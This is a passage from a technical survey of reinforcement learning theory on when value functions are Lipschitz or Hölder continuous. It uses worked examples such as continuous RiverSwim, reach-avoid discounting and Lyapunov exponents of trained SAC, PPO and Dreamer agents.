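The condition adds up the effects of the dynamics and the policy, even when the policy works against the dynamics. Suppose that the next state is 1.05s + a, the reward is −|s| and the policy is a = −0.5s. Then B = 1.05 + 0.5 = 1.55, and the condition fails. But the next state is just 0.55s, so

$$V(s) = -\frac{|s|}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.55} \approx -2.2\,|s|,$$

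which has a constant of 2.2. Gelada and colleagues give a bound that avoids this problem by measuring the constants of the rewards and transitions with the policy already in place. The transition constant is then 0.55, and the bound is exact.

Discrete actions create another difficulty. If any two different actions are distance 1 apart, L<sub>π</sub> is the policy's constant in total variation distance. Suppose one action moves the state 0.1 to the left and the other moves it 0.1 to the right, so that L<sub>P</sub><sup>s</sup> = 1 and L<sub>P</sub><sup>a</sup> = 0.2. At γ = 0.99, L<sub>π</sub> must then be below about 0.05. The softmax policy in the previous section's two-action example has a constant of β/2, so β would have to be below about 0.1, which makes the policy act almost at random.

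Gelada and colleagues also point out that the condition is unnecessary when episodes end after finitely many steps, because the sum of constants then has finitely many terms. The resulting bound can still be very large. With A = 1, B = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 51 for episodes of 20 steps and about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> for episodes of 500.

This argument also requires the episode to end at a fixed step. In Cart Pole, the episode ends when the pole passes 12 degrees. If the pole is certain to fall, the return depends on the whole number of steps it lasts. The return is 18.2 from states where the pole lasts 20 steps and 19.0 from states where it lasts 21, so the value jumps by 0.82 at the boundary between these two sets of states.

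### Optimal and suboptimal policies

A greedy policy that ever changes its action has no finite L<sub>π</sub> on a connected state space, so the condition for a fixed policy never covers it. The optimal value function can be Lipschitz all the same. Gelada and colleagues prove that V* and Q* have constants of at most

$$\frac{L_r^s}{1 - \gamma L_P^s}$$

in the state whenever γL<sub>P</sub><sup>s</sup> < 1, with no condition on the policy. The proof repeats the argument above with the highest Q-value in place of the policy's average, and taking the maximum is a non-expansion.

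As in the previous section's two-action example, the optimal action then switches only where two actions tie, so the switch causes no jump in V*.

A suboptimal policy can switch between actions of unequal value. In a counterexample from Le Lan and colleagues, the Q-values of a policy's two actions are

$$Q^\pi(s,0) = s, \qquad Q^\pi(s,1) = s + 1.$$

The policy takes action 0 when s is negative and action 1 otherwise. Both Q-values are 1-Lipschitz, but V<sup>π</sup> jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0. The optimal policy always takes action 1, and its value, s + 1, is continuous.

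An inaccurate critic can make an agent's value function jump. Suppose the agent acts greedily on a continuous network whose values are within e of its true Q-values, Q<sup>π</sup>. It switches actions where the network's values tie, and the true values there can differ by up to 2e. V<sup>π</sup> can therefore jump by up to 2e at the switch, even if Q<sup>π</sup> is continuous there. If the transitions are deterministic, V<sup>π</sup> can also jump by γ times as much between states whose successors lie on either side of the switch.

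Le Lan and colleagues also show that a discontinuous reward need not make V* discontinuous. In one example, the first action always earns 1, and the second earns 0 or 0.5 depending on which side of a threshold the state is. The first action is always best, so V* is 100 everywhere at γ = 0.99. Their appendix gives both actions the same value, but the second action's Q-value jumps from 99 to 99.5 at the threshold.

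### A staircase in a river

A reward for reaching a goal often makes V* jump. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a continuous version of RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration. The state s is a swimmer's position, which starts at 0. The swimmer chooses a stroke a between −a<sub>max</sub> and a<sub>max</sub> and moves to s + a − c, where c is the strength of the current. The episode ends with a small reward at −1 or a larger one at 1.

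Unless the small reward is too tempting, the best policy is to swim right as hard as possible everywhere. The swimmer then gains a net distance of a<sub>max</sub> − c per step, and

$$V^*(s) = r\,\gamma^{\,n(s)}, \qquad n(s) = \left\lceil \frac{1 - s}{a_{\max} - c} \right\rceil,$$

where r is the larger reward and the brackets round up to a whole number of steps. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a net distance of 0.1, the function is a staircase.

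| Position | Steps to the goal | V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 up to 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 up to 0.9 | 2 | 0.9801 |
| 0.7 up to 0.8 | 3 | 0.9703 |
| 0 up to 0.1 | 10 | 0.9044 |

At s = 0.9, V* jumps from 0.9801 to 0.99. (Their formula discounts the goal reward on the last step too. Without that, every value would be divided by 0.99 and the jumps would be in the same places.) The transition function is 1-Lipschitz in both the state and the action, so γL<sub>P</sub><sup>s</sup> = 0.99 and that part of the condition holds. The jumps come from the reward, which is 0 just short of the goal and 1 at the goal.

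Q* also jumps as the action changes. With no current, a swimmer at 0.95 reaches the goal with any stroke of at least 0.05, but with a slightly weaker stroke it needs an extra step.

In RiverSwim the value function jumps and the optimal policy is constant, the reverse of the two-action example. Because the policy is constant, a faulty position sensor would not harm an optimal swimmer. Smoothness in either the value function or the policy does not guarantee smoothness in the other.

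### How common the jumps are

Gottesman and colleagues argue that such jumps are the norm in continuous tasks with deterministic transitions and a goal that ends the episode. Every state from which the agent can reach the goal in one step has value r, the goal reward, while every state just outside that region has value at most γr. The value therefore drops by at least (1 − γ)r at the region's boundary.

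They also limit the size of the jumps. Suppose that whenever two states are at most d<sub>min</sub> apart, the agent can get from one to the other within k steps with probability 1 − p, and can stay nearby and try again if it fails. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one and continue from there. If no reward is negative, the two values therefore differ by at most

$$\frac{1 - \gamma^k}{1 - p\,\gamma^k}\,V_{\max},$$

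where V<sub>max</sub> is the highest value of any state. In the RiverSwim example k = 1 and p = 0, so the limit is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, exactly the height of the highest step. Gottesman and colleagues state the result for Q*, but the argument lets the agent choose its first action freely, so it holds for V*. Two Q-values at the same state can differ by far more if one of the actions ends the episode badly.

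The jumps in V* are therefore small when γ is close to 1 and the agent can undo its moves. Where it can't, as at the edge of a cliff, the limit does not apply, and V* can lose most of its magnitude in a single jump.

Random transitions smooth the staircase. When Gottesman and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03a<sub>max</sub> to each move, the jumps disappear from their plots, but the steepest part is still much steeper than the overall trend. In the example above, with no current and a<sub>max</sub> = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003. The slope at s = 0.9 is then about 0.0099 × 0.4/0.003 = 1.3, while the average slope of the staircase is about 0.1. Further from the goal, the noise of several steps adds up and blurs the staircase more.

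Noise gives a second sufficient condition, which requires neither a smooth reward nor a small γL<sub>P</sub><sup>s</sup>. If the next-state distribution is Lipschitz in total variation distance with constant K, the average of any bounded function over next states is also Lipschitz, with constant K times the function's range. For Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, K is about 0.4/σ. This gives a bound of about 130 for the noisy swimmer, which is a hundred times the actual slope.

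### Algorithms that assume a Lipschitz Q*

Many theoretical results nevertheless assume that Q* is Lipschitz. Le Lan and colleagues list several exploration algorithms that make this assumption, and one by Pazis and Parr (2013) that assumes the Q-function of every policy is Lipschitz. The assumption lets an agent bound the value of points it has not visited. If a visited point is worth 0.5 and L = 1, a point 0.2 away is worth at most 0.7, so the agent can ignore it once it has found a point worth more than 0.7. If L is infinite, the agent cannot rule out any unvisited point this way.

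Results about learned models have the same weakness. Asadi and colleagues bound the value error caused by an inaccurate model, but their bound is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the reward, which is infinite for a goal reward. If a model of RiverSwim predicts a net distance of 0.0999 instead of 0.1, it predicts two steps to the goal from s = 0.9 instead of one, and the value it gives that state is wrong by 0.0099. A model ten times more accurate would have the same value error.

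The size of the jumps is as important as their existence, since an error of 1% would hardly matter to most agents. Touati and colleagues (2020) weaken the assumption by allowing a fixed error on top of the Lipschitz bound, and show that their exploration algorithm tolerates it. The RiverSwim staircase satisfies this weaker assumption with a slope of 0.1 and a fixed error of 0.0099. A cliff edge would need a fixed error as large as the drop, and the bound would then barely constrain the value of any nearby state.

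Gottesman and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with a coarse-grained one, which ignores pairs of points closer together than a chosen distance α:

$$L_\alpha = \sup\left\{\frac{|Q^*(x) - Q^*(x')|}{d(x,x')} \;:\; d(x,x') \ge \alpha\right\}.$$

Here x is a state and an action together. L<sub>α</sub> is finite for every bounded function, and it approaches the ordinary constant as α shrinks to 0. For the staircase V* above, it takes these values:

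| α | L<sub>α</sub> |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

Beyond a distance of α, L<sub>α</sub> works like an ordinary Lipschitz constant. At a shorter distance d from a visited point, the bound has to go through a third point at least α from both, which gives L<sub>α</sub>(d + 2α). At α = 0.1, this leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04 right next to a visited point, four times the height of a step. Combining several values of α gives tight bounds at both short and long range, but the agent needs to know L<sub>α</sub> for each.

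Unlike L, L<sub>α</sub> can be estimated safely from samples, because a steep slope between samples much closer together than α does not affect it. It helps mainly early in learning. Gottesman and colleagues prove that if L<sub>α</sub> is at most half of L, using L<sub>α</sub> in Touati and colleagues' algorithm lowers the loss of reward during learning for at least the first 2/(3α) episodes, which is about 67 episodes when α = 0.01.

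They also ran an existing Lipschitz-based algorithm on RiverSwim with different values in place of L. The algorithm earned the most reward over 50 episodes when this value was about 1, close to the largest coarse-grained slope in their version of the task. The agent explored too much with larger values and too little with smaller ones. This is one small task, but it shows that the true function's Lipschitz constant need not be the best value to use.

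### The choice of distance between states

Whether V is Lipschitz also depends on how we measure the distance between states. Two points on opposite sides of a maze wall may be a centimetre apart in a straight line but many steps apart on foot. Gottesman and colleagues argue that a useful distance should reflect how quickly the agent can get between states. V* may jump across the wall when we use straight-line distance but change gradually when we use walking distance.

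At one extreme, if all pairs of different states are a distance 1 apart, every bounded function is Lipschitz, but the property then says nothing about similar states. Le Lan and colleagues compare more informative choices. The bisimulation metric treats states as close if every action gives them similar rewards and similar next states:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big(|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\,W_d(P(s,a), P(t,a))\big).$$

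W<sub>d</sub> is the Wasserstein distance that uses d itself to measure how far probability moves. Q* is always 1-Lipschitz in d, but d can be large between states with nearly equal values. In RiverSwim, a full stroke from position 0.9 earns the goal reward and one from 0.8999 earns nothing, so the two positions are at least 1 apart in d, although their values differ by 0.0099.

Le Lan and colleagues tested six metrics on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 200 states and 5 actions. They estimated the optimal values of some states by copying them from the nearest state with a known value. For V*, the best metric was a relaxed form of bisimulation that may match different actions in the two states. This metric does not guarantee that Q* is continuous, and it estimated Q* poorly. The largest difference in Q* over all actions worked best for Q*, but computing that distance requires knowing Q*.

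An agent can also learn its own distance between states. Gelada and colleagues do this by training a trunk φ together with a small model that predicts rewards and next features. They prove that if the model is accurate and a policy's value in it is Lipschitz in the features, states with similar features have similar values under that policy. The result concerns distances between features, so the trunk may still be steep or discontinuous in the observation. For RiverSwim, an ideal feature would be the number of steps to the goal. V* is very smooth in that number, but the number jumps as the position changes, so the discontinuity moves into the trunk.

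For observation perturbations, distance has to be measured in the units of the sensor's errors, such as metres, radians or pixel brightness. If a value function is Lipschitz only in some other metric, its Lipschitz constant doesn't bound how much these errors can change the value.

### Fitting a continuous network to a jump

No continuous network can match a jump exactly. If the target jumps by J at a point, the network's outputs just to the left and right of it are nearly equal, so the error on one side is at least J/2, whatever the network's Lipschitz constant. The constant determines how wide the affected region is. If the target is flat on both sides, a network with constant L needs a distance of at least

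$$\frac{J - 2e}{L}$$

to get from within e of one level to within e of the other.

Suppose that the value in some version of Cart Pole drops from 99.3 to 18.2 at a single angle, and that we want an error of at most 5. A critic with L = 10,000 per radian can meet this limit on both sides of the drop only at angles at least 0.007 radians apart. With L = 811, the minimum distance is 0.088 radians. With L = 100, it is 0.71 radians, which is wider than the whole range of angles the task allows.

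Training tends to favour the steep solution. If the data cover the region around a jump of height J evenly, the smallest possible total squared error for a critic with Lipschitz constant L is J³/(12L), so doubling L halves it. Consistent with this, the classifier that Khromov and Singh measured was steepest along the boundaries between classes, where the correct label jumps. If the agent has little data near the jump, the training loss hardly changes with the slope there, and the critic may stay smooth and wrong. In Q-learning, such an error also spreads, because the training target for each state includes the network's value for the next state.

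Smoothing causes much less error when the jumps are small. A curve with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 can stay within 0.005 of the whole RiverSwim staircase. Smoothing may even help an actor that learns from the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The true Q* of RiverSwim is flat in the action between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the actor no direction. A critic that smooths the steps slopes upward towards stronger strokes.

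### When the discount factor decides

Another option is to change the target so that it has no jump. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, do this for reach-avoid problems, in which a controller must reach a target without breaking any constraint, whatever disturbances occur within given limits. Let r(x) be positive inside the target and c(x) positive where the constraints hold. Li and colleagues score an arrival at time t by

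$$\min\Big\{\gamma^t r(x_t),\ \min_{\tau \le t} \gamma^\tau c(x_\tau)\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the best score the controller can achieve against the worst disturbance. It is positive exactly when the controller can reach the target safely. Earlier methods used the same score without the discount.

They prove that this value is Lipschitz if γL<sub>f</sub> < 1, where L<sub>f</sub> is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state. The value's Lipschitz constant is then at most the larger of the constants of r and c. This bound lacks the factor 1/(1 − γL<sub>f</sub>) because the score depends only on the worst single moment, whereas a return adds up all of them.

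In their one-dimensional example, the state x moves to 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with a control u between −1 and 1 and a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is x < −1 and the constraint is x > −2. If x is below 0.5, the controller can always push it down to the target, though this takes a very long time when x is close to 0.5. If x is 0.5 or higher, the worst disturbance keeps it from reaching the target. Without discounting, the value jumps from about 0.5 to −1.5 at x = 0.5.

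With discounting, states at or above 0.5 have a value of 0. Just below 0.5, the value depends on how heavily γ discounts the long journey to the target. Working out the journey time from the dynamics gives approximately these values:

| Distance below 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000023 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.12 |

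At γ = 0.99, the value shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance from the boundary, with an average slope of about 0.2. At γ = 0.999, the value is 0.12 at a distance of one millionth, so the average slope is more than 100,000. The function is then continuous at the boundary but not Lipschitz. The threshold for losing Lipschitz continuity is γ = 1/1.01, or about 0.9901. It depends on how fast the dynamics separate nearby states, which the Lyapunov exponent measures over long runs.

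The smoother value function is harder to use near the boundary. At γ = 0.99, a state 0.01 inside the safe region has a value of only 0.0024, so a network error of 0.003 can give it the wrong sign. Li and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a very small γ can make the learned safe region too small.

They report that the Lipschitz value function speeds up learning. Smoothness may not be the only cause, because their method also avoids solving a series of problems with γ rising towards 1, which earlier methods had to do. In a 12-dimensional drone race, their learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of sampled states that the network had placed inside the safe region, and in a simulated highway task it succeeded from 99.2%. Some failures may come from an imperfect policy and others from a misplaced boundary. In both tasks, the policy succeeded from every sampled state that also passed a separate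 check covering all disturbances within the limits.

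## How a small perturbation grows over many time steps

An agent's action affects the next state, which affects the next observation and therefore the next action. A perturbation that slightly alters one action can therefore alter all the states, observations and actions that follow. The size of the effect depends on both the dynamics and the policy.

Suppose that the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, with the constants L<sub>P</sub><sup>s</sup>, L<sub>P</sub><sup>a</sup> and L<sub>π</sub> from the previous section, and that the agent observes the state directly. If two runs are in states a distance d<sub>t</sub> apart, their actions differ by at most L<sub>π</sub>d<sub>t</sub>, so

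$$d_{t+1} \le (L_P^s + L_P^a L_\pi)\,d_t = B\,d_t.$$

B is the growth factor per step, the same B as in the condition γB < 1. After t steps the distance is at most B<sup>t</sup>d<sub>0</sub>.

### One disturbance or an error at every step

A gust of wind that pushes the pole disturbs the state once. The agent then observes the new state correctly, and the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs is multiplied by at most B at each step.

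A faulty sensor adds something new at every step. If it is off by up to ε each time, the two runs' actions differ by at most L<sub>π</sub>(d<sub>t</sub> + ε). Starting from the same state, we get

$$d_t \le L_P^a L_\pi\,\varepsilon\,(1 + B + B^2 + \dots + B^{t-1}).$$

The table compares the two cases after 100 steps. In the last column, each sensor error moves the next state by 1 unit.

| B | One disturbance of 1 unit becomes at most | Errors at every step add up to at most |
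|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 170 |
| 1.1 | 14,000 | 138,000 |

When B is below 1, a single disturbance to the state dies out, but repeated errors leave a lasting offset. A single wrong observation changes one action, which disturbs the state once, so its effect also dies out.

B can greatly overestimate how much a disturbance grows when the policy counteracts the dynamics. In the previous section's example, with the policy a = −0.5s, B = 1.55 would allow a disturbance to grow 6,400-fold in 20 steps. The true factor is 0.55 per step, so the disturbance instead shrinks to less than a hundred-thousandth of its size. A constant sensor error of ε shifts the state by at most 0.5ε/(1 − 0.55), or about 1.1ε.

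### The Lyapunov exponent against the discount factor

The actual growth factor usually varies from step to step. The Lyapunov exponent λ is its long-run average on a logarithmic scale, for a very small disturbance in the direction that grows fastest:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{d_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

If every distance grows by a factor c per step, the Lyapunov exponent is λ = ln c. With λ = 0.1, a disturbance grows tenfold about every 23 steps. If λ is negative, the disturbance shrinks.

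In a bounded state space, the growth has to stop. If no two states are more than D apart, a disturbance of size d<sub>0</sub> growing exponentially at rate λ can reach that limit after about ln(D/d<sub>0</sub>)/λ steps. Knowing the initial state a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only about 6.9/λ steps of predictability.

The value function discounts a difference at step t by γ<sup>t</sup>, so discounting at rate −ln γ counteracts growth at rate λ. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) formalized this as a theorem in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. They assume a deterministic policy, a bounded state space, and locally Lipschitz dynamics, costs and policy. They also assume that d<sub>t</sub> ≤ M e<sup>λt</sup>d<sub>0</sub> at every step for some constant M, because λ describes only long-run growth.

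If λ < −ln γ, the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state. Let C be the Lipschitz constant of the cost per step, with the policy already in place. Then

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,C M e^{\lambda t} d_0 = \frac{CM}{1 - \gamma e^{\lambda}}\,d_0.$$

The geometric sum converges exactly when γe<sup>λ</sup> < 1, or equivalently λ < −ln γ. A remark in the paper mistakenly gives the sum's denominator as 1 − (λ + ln γ) instead of 1 − γe<sup>λ</sup>. The paper's conclusion still holds, but the constant is wrong. For example, if the state never moves, the cost is |s|, and γ = 0.99, then the value is 100|s|, so the constant should be 100, whereas the remark's formula gives 0.99.

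If λ > −ln γ, the sum diverges, so we split it at step T = ln(D/d<sub>0</sub>)/λ, when the disturbance may have grown to size D. Up to T the terms grow geometrically, and their sum is a fixed multiple of the last one, which is proportional to γ<sup>T</sup>. After T the two states differ by at most D, so the remaining terms also add up to a multiple of γ<sup>T</sup>. Substituting T gives

$$\gamma^T = \left(\frac{d_0}{D}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} < 1.$$

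The value function is therefore Hölder continuous with power α, and the assumptions don't guarantee any stronger form of continuity. At γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01005, which corresponds to the previous section's limit of about 1% growth per step.

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, give the bound in closed form and extend it to random systems, assuming the expected distance grows by at most a fixed factor per step. When that factor is 1/γ, they show that the value function is Hölder continuous with any exponent below 1. In continuous time, they construct a system that attains their bound, so the bound cannot be improved without more information.

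The value function is not always rough above the threshold. For example, if the cost is the same everywhere, V is constant no matter how fast the states separate.

### A state change of one millionth

Wang and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that the power α can't be improved in general. The state lies between −1 and 1, the next state is the action clipped to that range, and the cost of each step is |s|. The policy is a = θs, and we take θ = 1.1 and γ = 0.99.

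An agent that starts at exactly 0 stays there and pays nothing. From any other state, the distance from 0 grows by 10% per step until the state reaches the edge, where the agent pays 1 per step forever. Here λ = ln 1.1 ≈ 0.0953, so α = 0.01005/0.0953 ≈ 0.105. Their lower limit on the total cost from a starting state d<sub>0</sub> is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d_0^{\,\alpha} \approx 99\,d_0^{\,0.105}.$$

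For d<sub>0</sub> = 0.000001 this is about 23, out of a possible 100. Summing the costs directly gives the exact values.

| Starting state | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 6.0 |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 12.5 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 25.9 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 53.7 |

Each thousandfold reduction in the disturbance only about halves the loss in value. With θ = 1.005 instead, λ is about 0.005, below the threshold, and V is Lipschitz with a constant of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 1.005), or about 198. A disturbance of one millionth then lowers the value by at most 0.0002.

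This system is not chaotic, since every positive starting state ends at 1. The exponent is positive at 0 because 0 is an unstable equilibrium, like an uncontrolled pole standing exactly upright. V is steep only at 0.

### What repeated observation errors cost an optimal agent

An agent that knows Q* and acts greedily on perturbed observations is much better protected. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of Q* in the state. At each step, if the observation is perturbed by ε, the agent still chooses an action b<sub>t</sub> whose Q*-value is within 2Lε of the best, as shown earlier for a single decision.

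To add up these losses, let G<sub>t</sub> be the agent's expected return from step t onwards. Then

$$V^*(s_t) - G_t = \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,b_t)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) - G_{t+1}\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from the current decision, at most 2Lε. The second has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later. Repeating the step gives 2Lε(1 + γ + γ² + …), so

$$V^*(s_0) - G_0 \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

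This bound holds even if an adversary picks the worst error at every step. It does not contain the growth factor B, because Q* already includes the later effects of each action. If nearby trajectories separate quickly, L can still be large or infinite, which makes the bound useless.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when 2Lε < 1. In Cart Pole with γ = 0.99, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 20 of a possible 100. With the earlier constant of 811 per radian, the bound is informative only if the angle error stays below about 0.0006 radians, or 0.035 degrees.

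The previous example does not contradict this result, since the policy a = 1.1s is not greedy for Q*. In that system the best action is always 0, which moves the state to 0 at once, and the optimal total cost is |s|. A greedy agent with the correct Q* chooses 0 whatever it observes and loses nothing, so the jump from 0 to 25.9 results from the bad policy.

If a learned Q-function has errors of up to e, the loss per decision is up to 2Lε + 2e, as shown earlier, and dividing by 1 − γ bounds the total loss. With e = 3 and γ = 0.99, the network's errors alone add 600 to this bound, six times the largest possible return in Cart Pole.

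For policies that output probabilities, a bound by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, does not need a correct or smooth Q-function. If the worst perturbation at each step moves the action distribution by an average total variation distance TV, the loss in return is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\text{TV},$$

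where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest absolute reward and the average is over the states that the unperturbed agent visits. This corrects an earlier bound whose constant was too small, by 1% at γ = 0.99 and by a quarter at γ = 0.5.

The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the bound covers the worst case, in which one changed action ruins the rest of the episode. Returns can't differ by more than 2R<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if TV is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, this means the perturbations must move less than 1% of the probability on average.

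### Errors that compound in a learned model

Some agents learn a model of the environment and plan by feeding its predictions back into it. Each prediction then adds a new error to those carried over from earlier predictions.

Asadi and colleagues bound the result in Wasserstein distance. Suppose that the model's next-state distribution is always within Δ of the true one. For a fixed sequence of n actions, the predicted and true distributions are then at most

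$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

apart, where K is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and that of the true dynamics. The proof compares both with a third distribution, which we get by applying the model to the true state at step n − 1. This differs from the model's own prediction by at most K times the previous error, and from the truth by at most Δ. Applying the true dynamics to the predicted state instead gives the same result with the other constant. For Δ = 0.01 the bound takes these values:

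| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

For K = 0.9, the error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K) = 0.1, so the model is usable at any horizon. For K = 1.1, the model is useful for perhaps 20 steps. The bound is exact when the dynamics are deterministic and linear.

A very smooth model cannot both escape the growth and be accurate, even though the smaller constant determines the growth. If the true dynamics move two states from a distance of 2 to 2.2 and the model moves them to 1.8, the model must be off by at least 0.2 for at least one of them.

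Their value-error bound is γCΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), where C is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. They state it for K below 1/2, but the sum used to derive it converges whenever γK < 1. With C = 1, Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.1 at K = 0.9 and 99 at K = 1.

### Exponents of trained agents

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents for trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 agents on seven simulated control tasks. They followed disturbances of size 0.0001 for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small. A controller that took no action had an exponent of 0 in every task, so any growth came from the learned policies.

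On three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents and disturbances died out. On the four tasks with a simulated walker or running cheetah, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all had positive exponents. Dreamer V3's exponents were positive on all seven tasks, ranging from 0.015 to 0.169. In one test with a SAC walker, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs separate after about 50 steps and visibly changed the total reward.

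*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) measures the exponents for SAC and PPO agents trained on larger robots, namely two-legged walkers and humanoids, and then trains the agents further for stability. This second stage ignores the task. It picks the best of 128 recorded runs and rewards the agent for staying close to it. The table gives the exponents, along with the Hölder power that the theorem guarantees for SAC before the second stage.

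| Task | SAC | Guaranteed power | SAC after GIFT | PPO | PPO after GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.043 | 0.23 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.066 | 0.15 | 0.0047 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Walker Run | 0.084 | 0.12 | 0.0106 | 0.107 | 0.064 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.065 | 0.15 | 0.0057 | 0.012 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.192 | 0.05 | 0.0034 | 0.012 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.206 | 0.05 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

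The SAC agents used γ = 0.99, so their threshold is 0.01005, and all of them started above it. In Humanoid Walk, a disturbance doubled every 3.6 steps. After the second stage, only the Walker Run agent remained above the threshold, by less than the measurement uncertainty. The rewards barely changed. In Humanoid Walk, for example, the reward went from 920 to 940 out of 1,000.

The results for PPO are weaker. PPO used γ = 0.995, which halves the threshold to 0.005, and four of its six exponents stayed above that. Its largest reduction was about threefold, although the paper describes a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms, and its Walker Walk exponent rose slightly. PPO's low exponents on the humanoid tasks are also misleading, because its agents scored only 84, 28 and 12 out of 1,000 and had not learned to stand or walk.

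Young and Pugeault trace the instability to the reward. Humanoid Walk rewards the height, angle and speed of the torso and leaves the other parts of the body unconstrained. This also explains how an agent can score 920 while its exact movements are unpredictable. The agent may put its feet down at different times in two runs and still earn the same reward.

Some trained agents damp disturbances instead of amplifying them. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), recurrent agents in mazes settled into repeating cycles with exponents that were often between −0.1 and −0.4. In one test, the most common exponent was about −0.004, which means a disturbance takes about 170 steps to halve. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports similar cycles in mazes and in a set of video games. Agents generally returned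 to the same cycle after a disturbance, but took much longer in two of the games, Bossfight and Bigfish. That experiment disturbed only the agent's memory, so it does not show what happens after a disturbance to the environment's state.

### Rough landscapes in the policy's weights

Wang and colleagues prove the same Hölder result for the return as a function of the policy's weights. Above the threshold, the return can be fractal, meaning that it is jagged at every scale, and its gradient may not exist. To test for this, they added random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights and measured how the variance of the return shrank as σ decreased. For a function of Hölder power α, the variance scales as σ<sup>2α</sup>, so a slope of 2 on a log-log plot indicates a Lipschitz function.

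For an inverted pendulum the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated power was 0.43 at γ = 0.9. The curves for the acrobot and for a one-legged hopper became rougher as γ rose to 0.99. The weights were drawn at random, so these results describe the tasks and the architecture, not trained agents.

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) conclude in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that if a small update to the policy can change its value abruptly, the critic needs many updates to keep up. Increasing the number of critic updates per iteration was enough for a basic policy gradient method to match or beat PPO on standard continuous-control tasks. A better-trained critic could help for other reasons, so this gain does not prove that abrupt changes in value were the obstacle.

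### Short episodes

The previous section showed that the value function over a fixed number of steps is Lipschitz, but its constant can grow exponentially with episode length. The practical question is whether the episode ends before the disturbance becomes large.

In the one-dimensional example with θ = 1.1, a disturbance of one millionth takes 145 steps to reach the edge. It lowers the return by 0.06 over the first 100 steps, 12.5 over the first 200, and 25.9 in the long run. The slope at 0 of the value over 1,000 steps is finite, but it is about 10<sup>38</sup>.

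The same caution applies to the plots in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, which approximate each return by its first 1,000 steps. A finite-horizon return is smooth when the dynamics and costs are differentiable, so the jagged curves show extremely steep slopes at the scale of the plots. Such slopes are just as bad for an optimiser as a missing gradient.

Worst-case guarantees over a fixed horizon shrink quickly even for stable agents. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) analysed an agent that swings up a pendulum and holds it upright. All the trajectories it examined converged to the goal, but its method could certify a final error of 0.05 only for small initial disturbances, because its bound grows exponentially.

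### What noise smooths

Random disturbances can smooth a value function that is rough without them. Harder and Peitz illustrate this with the logistic map, in which the next state is 4s(1 − s) and the reward is s. Nearby states separate by a factor of 2 per step on average, so λ = ln 2 and the threshold is at γ = 1/2. For every γ from 1/2 up to 1, the value function has no derivative at any point.

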